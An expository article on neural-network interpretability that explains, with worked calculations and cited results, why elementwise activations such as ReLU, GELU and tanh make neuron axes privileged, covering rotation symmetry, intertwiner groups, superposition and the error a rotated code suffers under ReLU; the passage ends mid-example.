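# Why elementwise nonlinearities such as ReLU and GELU favour features stored along neuron axes

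## Hidden layers, features and rotations

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by alternating two kinds of step. The linear step multiplies the list by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector. The nonlinear step applies a fixed function to each number separately. The best-known such function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the nonlinear steps, a hundred layers would be equivalent to a single linear step.

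A hidden layer's activations are a point in a space with one coordinate per neuron. An elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU or GELU acts on each coordinate separately, so it treats the coordinate directions differently from the diagonals between them. Single neurons in trained networks sometimes have a clear meaning, such as a neuron in an image classifier that fires only for curves, and a common explanation starts from this difference in treatment. The explanation is plausible, but it combines several claims that need separate support.

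Whether concepts sit on single neurons affects how researchers reverse-engineer a network. If they do, a researcher can read the network one neuron at a time. If each concept spreads across many neurons, the researcher first has to find the right directions, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) wrote that neurons with one clear meaning seem rare in language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement.

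### A network with one hidden layer

The smallest network that shows the effect has one hidden layer. For an input vector x it computes

z = W₁x + b₁,  h = σ(z),  y = W₂h + b₂.

Each entry of the middle vector belongs to one neuron. Row i of W₁ holds neuron i's input weights, and its pre-activation zᵢ is the weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias. The activation function σ turns zᵢ into the neuron's activation hᵢ. Column i of W₂ holds the output weights, which determine how much hᵢ adds to each output. For a ReLU neuron with input weights (1, −2) and bias 0.5, the input (3, 1) gives a pre-activation of 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the neuron outputs 1.5. The input (1, 1) gives −0.5, so it outputs zero. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, defines a neuron simply as one coordinate of a layer.

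The same formula describes the MLP ("multilayer perceptron") block of a transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). There the input x comes from the residual stream, a vector that every block reads from and adds to. The hidden layer is typically much wider than that stream.

Four activation functions matter here. Their values at a few inputs give a feel for them:

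| Function | Formula | z = −3 | z = −1 | z = −0.1 | z = 0.1 | z = 1 | z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(z, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | −0.004 | −0.159 | −0.046 | 0.054 | 0.841 | 2.996 |
| SiLU | z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | −0.142 | −0.269 | −0.048 | 0.052 | 0.731 | 2.858 |
| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | −0.995 | −0.762 | −0.100 | 0.100 | 0.762 | 0.995 |

ReLU consists of two straight pieces that meet in a corner at zero.

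GELU multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived it as the average output of a neuron that randomly either passes on its input or outputs zero, and is more likely to pass on larger inputs. The curve resembles ReLU with a smooth bend instead of a corner. It dips to about −0.17 near z = −0.75 and approaches ReLU when z is large in either direction.

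SiLU has the same form as GELU, but with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) in place of Φ. Its dip below zero is wider and deeper than GELU's. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) gives the minimum as about −0.28, near z = −1.28.

The S-shaped tanh rises steeply through zero, flattens out at −1 and +1, and has no dip.

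ReLU, GELU and SiLU are more closely related than their formulas suggest. *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017) studies a family called Swish, which multiplies z by the logistic function of βz. Setting β = 1 gives SiLU, and letting β grow without limit gives ReLU. Setting β = 1.702 gives a fast approximation to GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. GELU is therefore nearly SiLU shrunk by a factor of 1.7 along both axes, so a comparison between them means little without stating how large the pre-activations are. Input size also matters because GELU and SiLU are nearly linear close to zero, where they return roughly half their input at z = ±0.1, while ReLU has a corner at zero however small the inputs are.

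LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma use gated layers, which are not strictly elementwise, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out. Each hidden unit in a gated layer has two pre-activations, and the layer applies σ to one and multiplies the result by the other. The multiplication is still coordinate by coordinate, so it also singles out the axes, but a theorem about plain layers doesn't automatically apply to gated ones.

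### Features as directions

The hidden activations for one input are a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Moving the point along the axis of neuron i changes only that neuron's activation, hᵢ, while moving it in a direction that isn't along any neuron's axis changes several activations.

"Feature" is a slipperier word. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers mean by it: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an element of a sparse autoencoder's learned list, or a component of a circuit. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and declined to commit to any of them. The calculations about rotation need only a modest version, in which a feature is a variable, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents along some direction. Give feature i the value fᵢ and the direction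 wᵢ. The hidden vector is then the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

When the directions are perpendicular and have length one, projecting h onto wᵢ returns fᵢ exactly. A feature can be a complicated function of the input, since only the step from feature values to activations has to be linear. This linearity is an idealisation, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation in some settings. They cite several counterexamples, including features that need more than one dimension.

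Suppose a layer has two neurons that must carry two features, with values a and b. The aligned code gives each feature its own neuron, h = (a, b). Rotating it by 45° gives the rotated code, h = ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, both neurons have a value of about 0.71. The rotation loses no information, since (h₁ + h₂)/√2 gives back a and (h₂ − h₁)/√2 gives back b. The two codes are therefore equally good as long as no nonlinearity is applied to h.

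### A linear layer has no preferred axes

An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix R with RRᵀ = I, where Rᵀ is R with rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by Rᵀ undoes multiplying by R. An orthogonal matrix preserves lengths and angles, so it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. The machine-learning literature tends to call both cases "rotations".

Now take the activation function out of the network and ignore the biases. The hidden vector is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. Replace W₁ by RW₁, which rotates the hidden vector, and replace W₂ by W₂Rᵀ, which rotates it back:

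(W₂Rᵀ)(RW₁) = W₂(RᵀR)W₁ = W₂W₁.

The output is the same for every input. (If there is a bias b₁, it becomes Rb₁ and the rotations still cancel.) For example, if the hidden vector is (3, 1) and the output weights are (2, 1), the output is 7. A 45° rotation turns the hidden vector into (1.41, 2.83) and the output weights into (0.71, 2.12), and the output is still 1 + 6 = 7. Nobody could tell the two networks apart from their inputs and outputs, but their second hidden coordinates differ, so it is pointless to ask what that coordinate "means" in a linear layer.

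*Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same cancellation works with any invertible matrix M before the layer and M⁻¹ after it. Rotations still make for the fairest comparison between codes, because they don't stretch anything. Perpendicular features stay perpendicular, and the sum of the squared weights stays the same, so even a training penalty on that sum, which discourages large weights, is equal for the original and the rotated copy.

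Engineers use this freedom when they compress language models by quantization, which stores a model's numbers at low precision. Quantization works poorly when a few coordinates hold values far larger than the rest, and a rotation spreads those values across many coordinates. *SpectrumQuant* (2026) writes the identity as Y = XRRᵀW. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotated the residual stream of LLaMA 2 models by folding the rotation into the surrounding weight matrices, which removed the outliers and left the output unchanged.

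*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains why the residual stream can be rotated despite the model's nonlinearities. The input weights of each block cancel the rotation before the activation function acts, and the output weights restore it afterwards. Ashkboos and colleagues also wanted to rotate the hidden activations inside the block, after the nonlinearity. They could fold the inverse rotation into the output weights, but the nonlinearity prevented them from folding the rotation itself into an earlier matrix, so they had to add an operation that computes the rotation every time the model runs.

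A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture itself makes different from other directions. By this standard, the hidden layer of an MLP block has one and the residual stream does not. Contrary to the theory, individual coordinates of the residual stream turn out to be special in practice. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* rules out layer normalization and rounding error as causes and provisionally attributes the effect to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. The cancellation of R and Rᵀ means that the rotation doesn't change the function the network computes, but it doesn't guarantee that training is also unaffected by the choice of axes.

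### Superposition and mixed neurons

A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage et al.) gives the example of a neuron that fires for cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws.

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so reading one feature picks up some interference from others. Levine illustrates this with five directions in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, projecting onto one of them returns 1.31 instead of 1, because the cosine of 72° is 0.31. That error is tolerable if features are sparse, so that each is absent on most inputs and two seldom appear together.

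A layer with polysemantic neurons is not necessarily in superposition. The 45° code above stores two features along perpendicular directions in two dimensions, so it has no superposition, yet both of its neurons are polysemantic. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this contrast in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* to argue for a definition based on the angles between feature directions, regardless of the neurons. A rotation preserves those angles, so it can neither create nor remove superposition, but it can turn every monosemantic neuron in a layer into a polysemantic one. The pentagon has some mixing at any rotation, because its five features share only two neurons.

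### Three claims

The statement that elementwise nonlinearities favour features on neuron axes contains three claims:

1. The nonlinearity marks out axes. With σ in place, rotating the hidden layer and undoing the rotation afterwards generally changes what the network computes.
2. Storing features along those axes costs less. With the same number of neurons, the aligned code gives a smaller error than a rotated one, or reaches the same error with smaller weights or activations.
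3. Training arrives there. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights to reduce error, actually ends at the aligned code.

A nonlinearity that treats the neuron axes differently from other directions may help or hurt features stored along those axes, or make no difference. For example, suppose every pre-activation lies between −3 and 3. If we add a bias of 5 to each, ReLU receives only positive numbers and passes them through unchanged, and the output bias can then subtract whatever the shift added. ReLU still acts on each neuron separately, but a rotated code now survives the layer intact. Elhage and colleagues observed this in a toy network trained only to reproduce its input. When the network had a hidden bias, training pushed the biases up until the ReLUs behaved linearly. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues argue that the nonlinearity does create an incentive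 to align features with neurons, but that the gain from packing in extra features can outweigh it.

Training also doesn't necessarily produce the more efficient code, because gradient descent starts from a random point and can stop at a worse solution. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lecomte and others showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own, so a shortage of neurons can't explain those cases.

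Finding features on the axes of a trained network doesn't show that the nonlinearity made those axes a better place to store them, since the residual stream also has special coordinates and no elementwise nonlinearity acts on it. A better test is to apply the nonlinearity along different axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that when tanh was applied along an unusual set of axes in a small image network, the trained representations lined up with those axes and not with the ordinary neurons. This ties the alignment to the activation function, but doesn't show how much worse a rotated code would have done.

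## Why a per-coordinate function does not commute with rotation

In the linear network, R and Rᵀ cancelled because nothing stood between them. With an activation function σ in the middle, they cancel only if R can pass through σ, which means that rotating and then applying σ gives the same vector as applying σ and then rotating. The 45° rotation from the earlier example sends (z₁, z₂) to ((z₁ − z₂)/√2, (z₁ + z₂)/√2). For ReLU and z = (3, −1), the two orders give

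ReLU(Rz) = ReLU(2.83, 1.41) = (2.83, 1.41),

R ReLU(z) = R(3, 0) = (2.12, 2.12).

The two orders give the same result on a quarter of the plane, including at z = (3, 1), and different results on the rest.

New output weights can't repair this for all inputs, because the rotated layer gives the same output for some inputs that the original layer kept distinct. For example, without the rotation, ReLU turns the pre-activations (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) into (0, 1) and (0, 0), so they remain distinct. The rotation turns the same pre-activations into (−2.12, −0.71) and (−0.71, −2.12). All four numbers are negative, so ReLU outputs (0, 0) both times, and no later layer can recover the difference.

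Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, tested whether the later layers of small, trained image classifiers could learn to compensate for a rotation. They multiplied the pre-activations of one layer by a random orthogonal matrix, froze everything up to that layer and retrained the rest for as long as the original training had lasted. The networks lost much more accuracy than when the matrix only reordered the neurons and multiplied each by a positive number.

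### Which matrices pass through

That comparison comes from a general result. Godfrey and colleagues asked for which invertible matrices A there is an invertible matrix B such that

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z.

Whenever B exists, replacing W₁ by AW₁, b₁ by Ab₁ and W₂ by W₂B⁻¹ leaves the network's function unchanged. The matrices A for which B exists form a group called the intertwiner group of σ.

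| Activation function | Matrices that pass through |
|---|---|
| none (linear layer) | all invertible matrices |
| ReLU | permutations, combined with positive rescaling of each neuron |
| tanh | permutations, combined with sign flips |
| GELU, SiLU | permutations only |

Permutations commute with every elementwise function, because they only renumber the neurons. The remaining question, for a single neuron, is which factors λ make σ(λz) a fixed multiple of σ(z).

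ReLU commutes with scaling by any positive λ, because max(λz, 0) = λ max(z, 0). It does not commute with scaling by a negative λ, because for z < 0, ReLU(λz) is positive but λ ReLU(z) is zero.

For tanh, the only factors that work are λ = 1 and λ = −1, the latter because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Both tanh(λz) and tanh(z) level off at 1 or −1, so if one is a multiple of the other, the multiple must be 1 or −1, and then λ must be too. *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (2024) states the full theorem for tanh. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) examined image networks that had learned to respect left–right mirroring and found sign flips in the tanh networks, where some filters had a mirrored partner with all its signs reversed.

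For GELU, the condition GELU(λz) = μ GELU(z) means that λΦ(λz) = μΦ(z) for every nonzero z. As z approaches zero, both values of Φ approach ½, so μ must equal λ. Then Φ(λz) = Φ(z), which holds for all z only if λ = 1. The same argument works for SiLU, with the logistic function in place of Φ. Godfrey and colleagues proved the GELU case with a slightly longer argument, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that SiLU allows no rescaling either.

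ReLU, GELU and SiLU come close to allowing sign flips, because all three satisfy σ(−z) = σ(z) − z. For GELU at z = 1, this gives −0.159 = 0.841 − 1. Theiss, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, class these functions as "even-linear" because each is the linear term z/2 plus an even part, which has the same value at z and −z. The even part of ReLU is |z|/2. Flipping the sign of a neuron's input therefore changes its output by −z, which a trainable linear path around the layer could absorb but the neuron's own output weights can't.

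None of the nonlinear functions in the table commutes with a 45° rotation. In a layer with two neurons, tanh commutes with rotations of 90°, 180° and 270°, while ReLU, GELU and SiLU commute with no rotation, only with swapping the two neurons.

Godfrey and colleagues also showed that the neuron axes can be recovered from ReLU's group alone. The group contains exactly the matrices that send every positive half-axis to a positive half-axis, and any finite set of rays that the whole group maps to itself must lie along the axes. The ray through (1, 1) can't belong to such a set, because doubling one neuron moves it to (1, 2), tripling moves it to (1, 3), and every further scale factor gives a new ray. This argument depends on rescaling, but GELU's group contains only permutations. A layer has finitely many permutations, so they turn any ray into a finite set of rays. With two neurons, for example,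 a permutation either leaves the ray through (1, 2) in place or moves it to (2, 1). The axes therefore can't be distinguished from other directions by applying this test to GELU's group.

### The proof for ReLU

*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) gives a proof that uses only three kinds of input. Suppose ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z) for every z, and let eₖ be the vector with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere.

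1. Put in z = −eₖ. The right side is zero, so the left side is too, which means that column k of A has no negative entries. This holds for every k.
2. Put in z = eₖ. Since A has no negative entries, ReLU leaves Aeₖ alone, and the equation becomes Aeₖ = Beₖ. So A and B are the same matrix.
3. Suppose some row of A had two positive entries, p in column k and q in column m. Put in z = p·eₘ − q·eₖ. In that row, Az equals pq − qp = 0, so the left side is zero. On the right, ReLU removes the negative part of z and leaves p·eₘ, which A turns into pq in that row. But pq is positive, which is a contradiction.

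Each row of A therefore has exactly one positive entry and zeros elsewhere. Since A is invertible, these entries must fall in different columns, so A is a permutation with positive rescaling.

For other activation functions, Godfrey and colleagues compare slopes. Differentiating σ(Az) = Bσ(z) with respect to zⱼ gives, for row i,

σ′(aᵢ₁z₁ + aᵢ₂z₂ + …)·aᵢⱼ = bᵢⱼ·σ′(zⱼ).

If aᵢⱼ is nonzero and we vary every coordinate except zⱼ, the right side stays constant. The left side changes if any other entry in row i is nonzero, because the slope of a nonlinear function varies. So each row of A again has a single nonzero entry. This argument applies to every nonlinear σ that is differentiable at all but finitely many points.

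### When two networks must share their neurons

The intertwiner group describes ways of rewriting one network. Two networks that start from different random weights need not be rewritings of each other, even if they learn the same task equally well. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) gives conditions under which the neurons of two such networks must still correspond.

They start from a loose kind of agreement, in which an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) turns one network's pre-activations into the other's on every input of the task, without losing information. Suppose such maps exist at two adjacent layers. Then, in the earlier layer, every ReLU neuron that the task "uses" in one network has its own partner in the other, and the two pre-activations are equal up to a nonzero factor. A neuron counts as used under three conditions:

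- The task's inputs put its pre-activation on both sides of zero.
- Its output weights are not all zero.
- The boundary where it switches on does not coincide with another neuron's.

The proof compares where the two networks have corners, meaning points where the slope changes abruptly. As a function of the pre-activations, the next layer's input has corners exactly where a used neuron crosses zero. An affine map that loses no information neither removes nor creates corners, so both networks must have them in the same places. Two affine functions that are zero on the same boundary are multiples of each other, so each used neuron's pre-activation in one network is a multiple of a neuron's pre-activation in the other. The multiple can be negative, because ReLU(−z) has its corner in the same place as ReLU(z).

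The number of guaranteed matches depends on how hard the task is. If a layer has 100 neurons, and any network of that design must use at least 60 of them to reach a given loss, then at least 60 will have matches. Yamins and Nayebi summarise this by saying that hard tasks cause privileged axes.

The assumptions are demanding. Trained networks never agree exactly up to an affine map, although a second version of the theorem handles networks whose disagreement shrinks towards zero. A further theorem needs agreement only at the last layer and works backwards. It requires layers without redundant neurons and weights outside an exceptional set, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether training avoids that set. The proofs cover ReLU and softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), but the proof for GELU is only an outline. In transformers, the results apply to the hidden neurons of MLP blocks but do not single out any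 axes in the residual stream.

An experiment by Godfrey and colleagues suggests that permuting and positively rescaling neurons accounts for much, but not all, of the difference between two trained networks. They joined the early layers of one trained image classifier to the later layers of another. When they allowed only permutations and positive rescaling at the join, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers they tried. An unrestricted affine map brought accuracy nearly back to the original level.

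Even where the theorem applies, it matches neurons between networks but does not show that each neuron represents a single feature. If a neuron in one network responds to a mixture of French text and legal text, its partner responds to the same mixture.

### Equivariance error

Another weakness of the intertwiner group is that it only records which matrices pass through the nonlinearity exactly, not how far the others are from doing so. For example, leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a fixed slope s instead of replacing them with zero, and its group is the same as ReLU's for every s between 0 and 1. Yet with s = 0.9 the function is almost linear, so it nearly commutes with every rotation.

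Leaky ReLU with slope s can be written as sz + (1 − s) ReLU(z). The linear term sz commutes with every rotation, so the mismatch between rotating first and rotating last is 1 − s times the mismatch for ReLU. For z = (3, −1) and the 45° rotation, the ReLU mismatch is a vector of length 1. With slope 0.1 its length is 0.9, and with slope 0.9 it is 0.1. Godfrey and colleagues trained the same image classifier with different slopes, and its accuracy fell from 89.4% at 0.1 to 73.0% at 0.9 and 41.8% at 1, where the activation function returns its input unchanged.

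A smaller group also does not mean a larger departure from symmetry. GELU's group is smaller than ReLU's because GELU does not commute exactly with positive rescaling, but the discrepancy is mild. For standard normal inputs and large λ, Godfrey and colleagues put the typical gap between GELU(λz) and λ GELU(z) at about 0.127λ, roughly a fifth of the typical size of λ GELU(z).

Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, call the classification by groups "too coarse" and replace it with a number, the equivariance error:

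equivariance error = E‖σ(Rz) − Rσ(z)‖² / E‖σ(z)‖².

E is an average over the network's pre-activation vectors z. In the numerator, it is also an average over random orthogonal matrices R, including reflections. The example with ReLU and z = (3, −1) would contribute 1 to the numerator's average and 9 to the denominator's. On the same pre-activations, the numerator for leaky ReLU is 81 times as large with slope 0.1 as with slope 0.9.

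The error is zero for a rotation-equivariant function, one with f(Rz) = Rf(z) for every rotation R, even if the function is nonlinear. For example, dividing a vector by its length is nonlinear but treats all directions alike. An elementwise nonlinearity therefore singles out the axes because it acts on each coordinate separately, not just because it is nonlinear.

The measure depends on the pre-activations as well as on σ, and it can exceed 1. If most pre-activations are negative, ReLU(z) is close to zero, but a random rotation makes about half the coordinates positive, so the output after rotation is much larger. This can push the error into the hundreds in trained networks. The error can also be positive without any nonlinearity. A fixed map that doubles z₁ and leaves z₂ unchanged doesn't commute with rotations, but because it is linear, applying any invertible matrix A before the map is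 equivalent to applying a suitable matrix B after it. Jeong and colleagues used fixed maps of this kind as controls.

### Why a broken symmetry does not pick a direction

A large equivariance error means that rotating a code changes what the layer does to it, for better or worse.

Suppose a layer of two tanh neurons stores two features with identical statistics, and let C(θ) be the lowest error the layer can reach when its code is rotated by θ from the neuron axes. A 90° rotation swaps the neurons and flips one sign, which commutes with elementwise tanh, so C repeats every 90°. Swapping the two features along with the two neurons changes θ to −θ, so C(θ) = C(−θ). The symmetry of tanh implies nothing more about C. C(θ) could be 2 − cos 4θ, which gives the aligned code the lowest error, or 2 + cos 4θ, which gives it the highest error and makes the 45° code the best.

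With ReLU, some tasks favour the aligned code and others favour the 45° code. Let a and b be two features that are never negative. If the next layer needs both values, the aligned code works because ReLU leaves a and b unchanged. If the next layer needs only the amount by which a exceeds b, max(a − b, 0), the aligned code fails because no weighted sum of a and b equals that amount. In the 45° code, the neuron that receives (a − b)/√2 outputs that amount divided by √2.

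If we count a − b as the real feature in the second task, then that feature does lie on a neuron axis. In that case the task has determined which variable belongs on the axis, since ReLU has the same symmetry group in both tasks.

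## What a rotated code loses when it passes through ReLU

The informal argument for neuron-aligned features is that ReLU acts on each neuron's value independently. In any other coordinates its effect is "weird and confusing", as Neel Nanda puts it in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*. The examples below calculate the loss exactly for two features and two neurons. They don't come from the literature.

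### Two features and two neurons

Take two features x₁ and x₂ that are never negative, as when each measures how strongly something is present. The layer rotates them by an angle θ and applies ReLU, and the readout undoes the rotation:

z = Rx,  h = ReLU(z),  x̂ = Rᵀh,  with R = [[cos θ, sin θ], [−sin θ, cos θ]].

At θ = 0 the code is aligned. ReLU has nothing to remove, so x̂ = x.

Now choose an angle between 0 and 90° and let only the first feature be present, x = (a, 0). The pre-activations are (a cos θ, −a sin θ). ReLU replaces the second with zero, and the readout turns what remains into x̂ = (a cos²θ, a sin θ cos θ). The squared error is

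(a − a cos²θ)² + (a sin θ cos θ)² = a² sin²θ (sin²θ + cos²θ) = a² sin²θ.

With a 10° rotation, ReLU therefore removes 3% of the signal's energy (its squared length, a²), and with a 45° rotation it removes half. At 45° the readout is (a/2, a/2), so the feature that was present drops to half its original strength and the absent feature appears equally strong.

ReLU leaves the second feature unchanged when it is active alone, because (0, b) has the pre-activations (b sin θ, b cos θ) and neither is negative. Rotating in the opposite direction would make ReLU distort x₂ instead of x₁.

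Since Rᵀ undoes R, the difference x − x̂ equals Rᵀ(z − h). Rᵀ doesn't change lengths, so the squared error is ‖z − h‖², the sum of the squares of the negative pre-activations. This holds for any orthogonal matrix R and any number of neurons.

When both features are present, only the second pre-activation, x₂ cos θ − x₁ sin θ, can be negative. At 45° the error is (x₁ − x₂)²/2 if x₁ is the larger feature, and zero otherwise. For example, the input (3, 1) has an error of 2 out of an energy of 10, and (1, 3) has none. A large enough x₂ keeps the second pre-activation above zero, so the rotation loses most when features rarely occur together. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability p and, when present, has a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The 45° code then loses a fraction 1/4 − 3p/16 of the average energy, which is one sixteenth if both features are always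 present and almost a quarter if they are rare.

A rotated code passes through ReLU without loss for every nonnegative input only if the rotation matrix R has no negative entries. The rows of R are perpendicular, and perpendicular rows without negative entries can't have nonzero entries in the same column. Since R has as many rows as columns, each row must have exactly one nonzero entry, so R only reorders the neurons. The aligned code is therefore the only one with zero error, up to the order of the neurons.

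ReLU favours only the positive half of each neuron axis. At θ = 90°, the first feature lies exactly on the negative half of an axis, so the layer loses all of it, which is twice the loss at 45°.

The advantage also depends on the features being nonnegative. If x and −x are equally likely, the negative pre-activations contain half of the average energy at every angle, including zero. With the readout Rᵀ, such features have no preferred rotation.

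### Repairs and what they cost

A positive bias can prevent the loss, just as a bias of 5 made every ReLU linear in the earlier example. Here, if x₁ never exceeds A, adding A sin θ to the second pre-activation is enough. The neuron is then active even when neither feature is present, which uses activation energy, and the layer can no longer use the neuron's nonlinearity for computation.

The bias also works only for bounded inputs, because a large enough input outweighs any bias. A ReLU layer is injective if different inputs always produce different outputs. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020) proved in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* that a layer with biases is injective over all real inputs only if the neurons with non-negative biases would form an injective layer on their own with their biases removed.

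Another repair is to give a rotated coordinate two neurons, one that receives z and one that receives −z. Subtracting their outputs restores the coordinate, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). In the two-feature example the first coordinate is never negative, so three neurons are enough. With n nonnegative features and a rotation matrix without zeros, at most one row can have entries of a single sign, since two such rows couldn't be perpendicular. Every other coordinate needs two neurons, so the rotated code takes 2n − 1 neurons if the matrix has a single-sign row and 2n if it doesn't, compared with n for the aligned code.

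For features that can have either sign, the aligned code also needs pairs of neurons. Puthawala and colleagues showed that a ReLU layer needs at least 2n neurons to be injective on all inputs with n coordinates. Without biases, recovering inputs near x takes at least n active neurons, and recovering inputs near −x takes at least n others, because no neuron is active at both. With exactly 2n neurons, the input weights must come in opposite pairs, up to positive rescaling. The n pairs can point in any linearly independent directions, so an aligned code and a rotated one need the same number of neurons.

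Mixing without such structure requires many more neurons. *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer* (Xie, 2026) proves that large layers with independent, normally distributed weights become injective at a sharp threshold between 4 and 7 neurons per input coordinate. Numerical evaluation puts the threshold near 6.7, more than three times the number needed with sign pairs. About half the neurons are active at any one input, but injectivity requires at least n active neurons even in the input direction that activates the fewest.

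Some trained networks seem to have learned the sign-pair repair. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016) describes lower-layer filters in the image classifier AlexNet that are paired with filters of nearly opposite weights. This pattern fades in deeper layers. The paper proposes CReLU, an activation function that outputs both ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). Because CReLU produces two outputs for each pre-activation, using it in a layer of fixed width H, as in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), leaves room for only H/2 different pre-activations.

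Leaky ReLU partly fixes this without extra neurons. If it multiplies negative values by s, the readout Rᵀ has (1 − s)² times the error it has with ReLU. A nonlinear readout could recover everything by dividing the negative values by s, but it would also magnify any noise in them. Puthawala and colleagues note that inverting a leaky ReLU layer may be unstable when s is close to zero.

The remaining option is a better readout. At 45°, the input (a, 0) gives h = (0.71a, 0), and (0, b) gives h = (0.71b, 0.71b). These lie along different directions, so a linear readout can separate them:

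x̂₁ = √2(h₁ − h₂),  x̂₂ = √2 h₂.

This readout is exact when only one feature is present. When both are present, the squared error is twice the square of the smaller feature's value.

| Input x | Hidden h | Rᵀh | Squared error | New readout | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 2) | (1.41, 1.41) | (0, 2) | 0 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| (3, 1) | (2.83, 0) | (2, 2) | 2 | (4, 0) | 2 |
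| (1, 3) | (2.83, 1.41) | (1, 3) | 0 | (2, 2) | 2 |
| (2, 2) | (2.83, 0) | (2, 2) | 0 | (4, 0) | 8 |

For the random features described above, the new readout loses a fraction p/2 of the average energy. If each feature is present 5% of the time, the loss is 2.5%, compared with 24% for Rᵀ. If both features are always present, the new readout loses half the energy, and Rᵀ is far better. The sum of the new readout's squared weights is also three times that of Rᵀ, which matters if training penalises large weights. No readout, linear or nonlinear, can recover every input, because (4, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 2) all produce the same hidden vector.

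For sparse features, then, most of the 45° code's apparent disadvantage came from a poor choice of readout. The rest comes from inputs where both features are present, which have probability p². The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same point qualitatively: even if the best solution is aligned with the neuron axes, handling these rare inputs correctly reduces the loss only slightly, and regularization or the noise in gradient descent may outweigh that benefit.

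### Separate computations on separate neurons

So far the layer has only had to store two numbers. Hidden layers also compute, and this gives a different argument for alignment. Suppose each output depends on one feature only, y₁ = g(x₁) and y₂ = g(x₂). A neuron that receives both features then usually introduces a dependence that the target doesn't have. To detect it, take a function f of two features and compute

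D = f(x₁, x₂) − f(x₁, 0) − f(0, x₂) + f(0, 0).

If f is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂, D is always zero. For the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at the input (1, 1), D is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, call such a dependence a non-additive interaction. Two variables interact in this sense when the function can't be written as a sum of one part for each variable. They proved that inputs to a network can interact only if they meet at a common hidden neuron. In most cases, inputs that share a neuron do interact. So when each output depends on only one feature, mixing features on a neuron is unnecessary and usually creates cross terms that other neurons have to cancel.

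Dereich and Kassing (2021) give an exact condition for the cancellation in *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks*. A ReLU network with two inputs, one hidden layer and one output computes a piecewise linear function, and each hidden neuron bends that function along one straight line. Every line along which the target function bends needs at least one neuron. Along every other line, the neurons' bends must add up to zero. For example, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) bends along a diagonal. If the target function bends only along horizontal and vertical lines, other neurons that bend along the same diagonal must cancel this bend, and together the group contributes only a linear function.

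The linear function can still be useful, as the absolute value shows. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an aligned network computes |x₁| + |x₂| with four neurons, and Dereich and Kassing's theorem implies that three can't do it. But another solution with four neurons mixes the features on two of them:

2 ReLU(x₁) + 2 ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

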